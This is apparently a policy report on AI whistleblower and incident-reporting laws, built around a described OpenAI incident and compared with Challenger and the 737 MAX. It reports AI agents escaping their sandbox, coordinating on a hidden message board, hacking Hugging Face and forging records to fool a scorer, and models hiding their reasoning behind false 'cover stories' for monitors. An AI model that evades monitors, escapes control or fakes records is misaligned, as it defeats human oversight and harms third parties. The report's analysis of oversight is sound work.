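Balesni's objection reached the right people, and they largely agreed with it publicly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he wanted to prevent a race into designs that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it said was harder to monitor than earlier models. Pachocki's agreement was not enough to change what the company released. The launch does not prove that management ignored Balesni, since OpenAI had built Astra before he wrote his proposal, and no developer can prevent a race alone.

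On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the leaker, and its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of how OpenAI's models were built. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

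The researchers dispute the reasons. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter dated 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information and said the article had undermined their work. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him, though never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

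Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked its IT staff to remove the access nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the complaint against Wang unclear.

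OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings were unrelated to raising concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising them. The company also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, which it did not list.

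Some facts favour OpenAI. All three had publicly criticised the company or its industry while working there. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI had been determined to silence them, it could have acted earlier. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which are valuable to rivals.

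The vagueness of the charges counts against OpenAI. The three researchers say that nobody ever told them in writing what information they had mishandled. The disappearing messages don't help either side, because neither can show what they contained. Korbak called using disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, while OpenAI said it had never approved the use of Signal but did not dismiss anyone for that alone. Outsiders have no good way to tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI sincerely punished a breach of its rules or used the rules as a pretext.

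How the remaining employees interpret the dismissals matters most for the report step. If they don't know which conduct got their colleagues dismissed, cautious people will avoid anything similar, including conversations with evaluators that OpenAI itself approved. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but such fear is to be expected after an unexplained dismissal. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. Their complaint assumes the researchers' version of events, which OpenAI denies.

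OpenAI kept working with METR after the dismissals, although the researchers had feared it would stop, but the embedded evaluators it admitted in November got much narrower access than Altman had promised. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to outside safety organisations. Such rules would let employees share findings without guessing what was allowed, and let the company point to the exact rule when someone broke it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that by the end of October twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

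### Why staff stay silent

Most employees never do any of this, for several reasons, the most obvious of which is money. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back shares that employees have already earned, but those who leave generally give up shares they have not yet earned. A public warning may also lose money for colleagues who stay.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the details that would make a warning convincing are often trade secrets. Balesni worried about how future models would be built, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic has no access to model designs. An employee who thinks a design is dangerous may therefore be unable to share the evidence through the approved channel.

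Speaking up can also damage a career. Only a few companies train frontier models, and someone who loses a job at one over an alleged leak may struggle to get hired by another. Wang warned remaining OpenAI staff that "you could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outside organisations can reduce this risk a little. METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI named him as a suspected leaker, though he denies leaking.

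The evidence is usually uncertain. An engineer who notices an odd line in a log may be looking at a harmless bug. She also cannot judge the behaviour by whether it broke a law, since an AI agent that reads the wrong folder probably has not broken one. A bank employee who finds forged accounts at least knows that forgery is a crime.

Finally, many people stay because they think they can do more good inside, which is reasonable. While he was at OpenAI, Korbak pushed for METR to get wider access to the Hugging Face records and helped investigate why Astra had become harder to monitor, and he can do neither now that he has left. But the argument for staying applies equally well at every point in a career, so someone who accepts it may never speak out. It also depends on the company continuing to listen.

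Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a common cycle at technology companies. A company founds a safety team, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows and cuts the team's funding. Some members speak out. The company then breaks up the team and announces that everyone is now responsible for its work. Platformer saw versions of this at Meta, at Google and, in 2024, at OpenAI, which had dissolved the team that Aschenbrenner belonged to. A later report that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models have dangerous capabilities, is disputed and should not count as another example until the dispute is resolved.

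### The warnings of November 2026

By November, the press was reporting staff fears on a much larger scale. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on the 24th. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Internal tests had shown that some models were difficult or impossible to contain.

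These sources said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. That would be a serious change from July, when OpenAI's agents discussed their plans in plain text. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

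An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The company had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models and weakens the case for simply not releasing them.

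The article draws on so many sources at two rival companies that it is unlikely to reflect one disgruntled team. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources had seen the behaviour themselves, and nobody named a model or published a record of what it did. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask questions, but very little information for deciding which training run to halt.

A specific report from staff can be much stronger evidence of danger than general alarm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any month that a developer has a model able to escape its control. If staff voice general alarm in every such month, but also in 90% of the other months, hearing the alarm raises the chance only to about 11%. Now suppose an employee reports that a named model took particular keys, and that such reports come in half of the dangerous months but only 2%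 of the others. One report then raises the chance to about 74%. By late 2026, general alarm had become so common that it no longer helped to tell one month from the next. Executives were voicing it too, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

General warnings are still useful to people who want a policy that covers every developer. A government can slow all developers without knowing which model is dangerous, and 1,386 signatures are a better argument for doing so than a single log line. But such a policy costs far more than halting one run and needs many more people to agree, so it will usually take longer.

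OpenAI had both kinds of warning before the Hugging Face attack. The two employees' emails reached top executives but apparently did not mention a particular run. The team that saw the message board in May could have identified one, but its observation did not reach the leaders who needed it.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that, after the Axios article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees". In a public hearing, confidentiality would probably limit the employees to the general warnings Axios had already published. In a closed session, they could name the models and show Congress the records.

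## Whistleblower and incident-reporting laws for AI

Whistleblower laws affect whether an employer can fire an employee for showing Congress such records. They set out which reports are *protected disclosures*, for which the employer may not retaliate. Incident-reporting laws instead require the company to tell the authorities if something goes badly wrong, whether or not anyone on its staff wants to speak up. Both kinds of law mainly support the report step, so neither helps until somebody has recognised the danger.

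A whistleblower law for AI must specify who may report, since contractors, former staff and outside evaluators can see as much as employees do. It must also define the danger broadly enough to cover decisions that are reckless but legal. It has to set a standard of proof, and most laws require a reasonable belief, because an employee who needed certainty would wait until it was too late. It must specify who may receive reports and how soon companies must file them. Finally, it needs a remedy against employers who retaliate, since the protection is worth little without one.

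A team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board around 26 May 2026, and on 27 June the on-call responders traced a security alert to the same board. Suppose that an engineer on that team, working in San Francisco on an ordinary Californian contract, had written to California's attorney general and that OpenAI had dismissed her for it. (The letter and the dismissal are invented.) The laws differ on whether she would have been protected and whether OpenAI would have had to tell anyone.

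### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI, have extra duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special whistleblower protection to a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The responders of 27 June probably qualify, because handling incidents was their job. The engineer qualifies only if her duties cover that kind of risk. Someone who came across the message board while checking why a server was slow probably would not qualify.

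She would also need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was creating "a specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

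Agents that leave their sandbox and talk to one another arguably fit the last description. The size of the harm is harder to show. In May the engineer had seen notes on an internal server and some forbidden internet traffic, and a court could easily dismiss a billion-dollar disaster as speculation.

She is also protected by an older law, whatever her job. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a superior. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its framework breaks the law. The engineer could have reported a breach if OpenAI's framework had promised to halt any run in which agents escaped isolation, but not if the framework was vague on the point. A developer therefore partly decides how well the law protects its staff when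 it writes the framework.

SB 53 protects reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October therefore could not rely on it for their conversations with METR or Redwood, however well founded their concerns were.

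An employee who does qualify has strong protections. She need only show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the dismissal while the case continues, but must consider how the dismissal might frighten other staff when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court may award her lawyers' fees.

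Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report filed on 26 May could therefore have reached the board as late as the end of August, well after the attack on Hugging Face. Quarterly reporting lets directors see whether management ignores complaints, but it is far too slow for responding to an agent that has escaped control.

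### Why OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The agents at OpenAI caused no physical injuries, and no one has suggested that they caused a billion dollars of damage.

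Only the remaining kind of incident could plausibly apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, as long as the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly than that. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI's own controls, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The lawyer would still have to show that forged records aimed at an automated scorer subverted OpenAI's controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

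The state disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. If the whole attack did not meet the threshold, a message board in May certainly would not have met it either.

The fifteen-day deadline would have been a problem even under a broader definition. Counted from 26 May, it would have fallen on 10 June, the day before OpenAI began training the persistent model that it blames for most of the attack. Counted from 27 June, it would have fallen on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether a company "discovers" an incident when one team sees it or only when someone senior understands it, and at OpenAI those moments were weeks apart.

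Even a timely report would not have guaranteed action. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a training run. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Each fine is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, since the law's threshold for large developers is $500 million a year.

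Legislators had considered a tougher bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change is much of the reason the law does not cover the Hugging Face attack.

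In August OpenAI itself asked for a stronger statute. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the July attack but might not cover the message board, which was on OpenAI's own server, so the earliest sign might still have gone unreported.

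### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice details how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show compliance another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the Commission expected signatories to follow the code from August 2025 but could enforce it only from August 2026. The break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face happened between those dates.

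Signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and the deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Unlike California's definition, the cybersecurity category does not require an injury. The message board alone might not have been a serious breach. The agents' takeover of a server, which responders discovered on 5 July, is a stronger candidate. Five days after that discovery was 10 July, the day before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

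The code also requires a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events. This could have helped more than the deadline did, because OpenAI's responders never asked why the models were attacking the server, and anyone filling in a form with a question about root causes would at least have had to consider it. But the final report isn't due until 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a company could put off the root cause analysis.

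It is unclear whether the rules cover this case. Kodama and Chen note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Most of the July attackers were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. SB 53 is clearer because its definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and it requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

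Signatories to the code agree not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person acquired it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This could include a contractor. Loss of control counts as a systemic risk, and the code sets no minimum number of deaths. If the engineer had written to the AI Office, which has an online tool for such reports, OpenAI would have broken this commitment by dismissing her.

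However, she could not have done much about it. Enforceable protection comes from the EU Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to this field only since August 2026 and covers only employees whose contracts come under EU law. She would not have that protection today, although a colleague with the same job in Dublin would.

### New York's law and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as much like SB 53, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. If it had been in force and had covered these events, OpenAI would have had to report the message board by 29 May, or the alert by 30 June. Either date would have left time to act before the attack. But if New York defines an incident as narrowly as California does, the shorter deadline would not have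 helped, because OpenAI would not have had to report either event.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) would protect staff nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a detailed analysis published on 15 July 2026, supports the bill and calls for Congress to strengthen it. The bill had not become law by then, so it could not have helped anyone at OpenAI in May or June.

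The bill protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, as well as reports of violations of federal law. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They need only a reasonable belief, and they may report to a superior with power to investigate, the attorney general, a regulator or any member of Congress. The engineer would have a much better case under this bill than under SB 53, because she could argue that agents loose on the internet were dangerous without having to show a billion dollars in damage.

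The bill ties the danger to the employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to it, a phrase that could undo much of this protection. Gitau and colleagues call the condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. OpenAI could have pointed out that its responders investigated the alert on 27 June, then took the server offline and repaired it in July. Both responses were inadequate in hindsight, but the engineer would have had to convince a court of that. If she had reported on the first day, there would not yet have been a failure to respond. Gitau and colleagues rightly want Congress to delete the phrase.

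A worker who proves retaliation would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. Gitau and colleagues doubt this is enough at companies that pay largely in shares. They cite self-reported figures in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% in equity. Courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Many engineers also hold visas that depend on their employer, and the bill does not prevent a company from letting a visa lapse.

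The answers for the engineer and for OpenAI are below. The dates assume that the event counts as a reportable incident and that the reporting period starts on the day staff saw it.

| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | Would OpenAI have to report? | Deadline for 26 May / 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Uncertain; doubtful unless risk is part of her job or OpenAI broke the law or its own framework | No, judging by the state's view of the whole attack | Office of Emergency Services, 10 June / 12 July |
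| EU code and Directive | OpenAI promised not to retaliate, but she could not have enforced it | Uncertain; more likely after 5 July | European AI Office, 31 May / 2 July, if a serious cybersecurity breach |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Uncertain | Probably not, if its definition matches California's | New York State, 29 May / 30 June |
| Federal bill, had it been law | Probably, if she could show that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately | No; it deals with staff, not company reports | None |

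None of these laws deals with what seems to have gone wrong in May. Nothing public suggests that the team kept quiet for fear of dismissal. It saw the agents, but the information did not get far enough. Protection from retaliation helps employees who want to report but are afraid to. A reporting duty could also help employees who are not afraid, because a company facing a deadline has a reason to tell every team what to pass on. It would only help, though, if it covered agents that break out without hurting anyone.

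### Who checks that companies comply

SB 53 relies on developers to notice and report their own incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable. It presents the law as a first step that generates evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, but still concludes that California must strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

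Audits are the obvious remedy, and California nearly required them in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047. The bill, by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have required leading developers to undergo annual third-party audits and maintain a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that rules aimed at only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident.

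Illinois has since gone further than California. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315, written by Representative Daniel Didech, as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors.

California's audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but for now developers can still do so. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and a developer that uses one may reduce its legal liability. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls this framework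 voluntary.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029, anyone auditing an AI system for compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, assign someone who was materially responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year, or have financial or business ties that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for ten years. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, so their arrangement would have to satisfy the rule on financial and business ties if the evaluation counted as an audit under state law.

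Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and of a government-verified kill switch, an idea similar to one he vetoed two years earlier.

An annual audit would probably not have found the message board, which agents had used for less than two months when OpenAI took the server offline. It might have found something more useful, such as the lack of any rule requiring staff to escalate when agents communicate without permission. Checking a procedure like that can help a company catch an agent months later. But an auditor who never watches a live incident may not notice if staff don't follow the procedure.

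The EU's code comes closer to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Signatories are to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Such an evaluation would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack, as METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol did.

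### Lawful dangers and unprotected witnesses

In 2024, the staff who signed the "Right to Warn" letter complained that many serious AI dangers involve no illegal conduct. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that a user could coax the model into giving effective help with a biological weapon. An employee who tells the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke some law.

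SB 53 partly closes this gap by letting employees report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The gap remains for smaller dangers and for those the law doesn't list. LawAI's example is a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives. Such a model could help kill hundreds of people, but it fits none of the listed categories if a human terrorist carries out the attack.

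A general Illinois statute has a simpler test. It protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The engineer would have had a better chance of protection under this statute than under the AI-specific law in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

The other common complaint is that the law leaves some people out. LawAI praised an early draft of SB 53 for covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed contractors before passing it. The federal bill would include independent contractors but probably not the staff of outside evaluators. If a METR researcher found that a developer had hidden a test result, for example, the developer would be neither her employer nor her client. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to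 a non-public system under a written agreement.

Congress protected whistleblowers at public companies in 2002, but more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law to cover such employees, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees. Legislators writing AI whistleblower laws could avoid this problem by defining the protected group broadly from the start.

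The strongest reason for keeping protection narrow is that employees know valuable secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods under the guise of whistleblowing. A public disclosure could also teach criminals or hostile governments how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Federal law allows people to give trade secrets to officials or lawyers in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Someone reporting a danger that breaks no law cannot rely on this exception.

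This is a good argument for controlling who receives a report, but a weak one for restricting who may make it or what it may concern. A contractor who tells a secure government office about a dangerous model reveals nothing to a competitor. LawAI suggests a compromise that combines a broad test with a designated office or hotline. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. This protection is harder to justify for trade secrets, though an employee whose report an agency has ignored may see no alternative.

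Weakly founded reports are easier to manage than they sound. Suppose a broad law brings an office 100 reports a year, only two of which concern a model able to escape control, and each report takes two working days to check. Checking them all would take 200 days, or about one official's working year. Finding an official who can interpret a laboratory's logs would be harder than paying for one. The requirement that a danger be "specific" would also screen out general alarm of the kind staff voiced to the press in November.

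Secrecy agreements can still deter employees from reporting when the law protects them, because an employee who has signed one may not know that part of it is void. LawAI worried that the draft of SB 53 banned company policies against whistleblowing but did not mention individual contracts. The final law mentions contracts, and it requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights either at least once a year or through a permanent notice at work. The federal bill would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would also forbid companies from using the agreements to discourage reports, as American securities rules already do.

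### What the channels have carried so far

No whistleblower reports through the Californian or European channels are publicly known, nor are any company reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but the state did not need a confidential tip to learn of the hack because OpenAI had already disclosed it publicly.

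The lack of public reports does not show that none were filed, because SB 53 keeps them confidential. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain them through records requests and that even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed. An employee could have warned the attorney general in June without the public knowing. Confidentiality makes companies and staff more willing to report, but it also means that other developers will not see an incident report and search their own records, as Anthropic did in response to OpenAI's public admission.

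From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymised totals. If the Office's first report shows no incidents for 2026, when at least four developers' models broke into real systems, legislators will have good evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.

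## Professional checks in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and finance

AI laws are too new to have much of a track record. Spaceflight, aviation, medicine and finance have had inspectors, required signatures and reporting rules for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their failures almost hour by hour. These industries are a fairly generous test of the argument for relying on institutions, because most people in them wanted to prevent disasters and had procedures for doing so.

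### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the evening before the launch that cold weather might stop the seals from working.

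NASA had already classed the joint in December 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Hot gas damaged the joint's rings on several later flights. After serious damage on a 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

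On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight black soot had blown past the first ring in two of the joints. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point the engineers had prevailed.

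Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk in private, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

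Lund later testified that the two sides had switched roles without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rocket was ready, but that evening its engineers were trying to prove that it would fail. Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that proving the rocket would fail was impossible, because five of the six joints of this kind held the next day. If each joint independently had a one-in-six chance of failing, a prediction that a particular joint would fail would usually be wrong, but the chance that at least one of the six would fail would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%.

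The objection never reached the officials who made the final decision. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had settled the matter. The Commission concluded that the officials would very probably not have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

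The first three of the five steps had worked by the night before the launch. Damaged rings were the warning sign, engineers recognised it, and they told people who could stop the launch. Thiokol's managers then failed to act, and NASA's managers failed to pass the report on to Aldrich.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that managers had mostly followed safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them. Each time a booster came back with damaged rings, engineers studied the damage, worked out why the joint had still held, and formally accepted that much damage on future flights, so the next damaged ring looked normal. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*, where an organisation comes to accept repeated signs of danger because nothing has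 yet gone wrong.

Boisjoly's testimony supports her. One of the charts he used that night came from an earlier presentation and included the reasons for continuing to fly, which he said had been his "comfort basis" for launches within the temperatures already tried. The most determined opponent of the launch had therefore accepted damaged rings until the forecast temperature fell outside the range of past launches. Others on the call could also point out that soot had appeared after a launch at 75°F, which made the cold look like a weak explanation for the damage.

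The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the trouble was a blocked message, a better reporting channel would have saved the crew. If everyone who mattered had come to see damaged rings as normal, the message might have changed little. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the launch. That favours the first account, though he said it after the accident. The Presidential Commission also faulted earlier decisions, describing how managers had come to treat the joint as an acceptable risk. The shuttle was still flying with that joint in 1986 because the damage had come to seem normal, and it launched in such cold weather because the engineers' message was blocked.

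The staff who advised against stopping OpenAI's test in June 2026 were also judging behaviour that looked roughly normal for the setting. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from older industries to look for the same kind of drift at a generic AI developer that uses agents to write its code. In the arrangements they pieced together from public documents, reviewers check each code change separately, and nobody is clearly responsible for the combined effect of the changes on the safeguards. They did not study an actual company, so their analysis shows where drift could happen but not whether it has happened.

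### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The most detailed official account of the Boeing 737 MAX case is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote from about 600,000 pages of records. Its tone is partisan in places, but much of its evidence comes from internal documents of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

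The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed.

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees check designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of these representatives asked colleagues at Boeing what would happen if the sensor gave false readings or if MCAS activated repeatedly, the faults that later contributed to both crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to remove these faults. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but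 could find no record of having told the FAA.

On 28 October 2018 the fault appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain logged some of the warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The first flight was a nearly perfect warning, with no casualties, but it was lost at the report step.

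Just over a week after the crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December its analysts estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019.

The risk over a few months looked much smaller than that total, which makes the decision look less reckless. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Some 387 aircraft flying for eight months add up to about 258 aircraft-years, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 3%.

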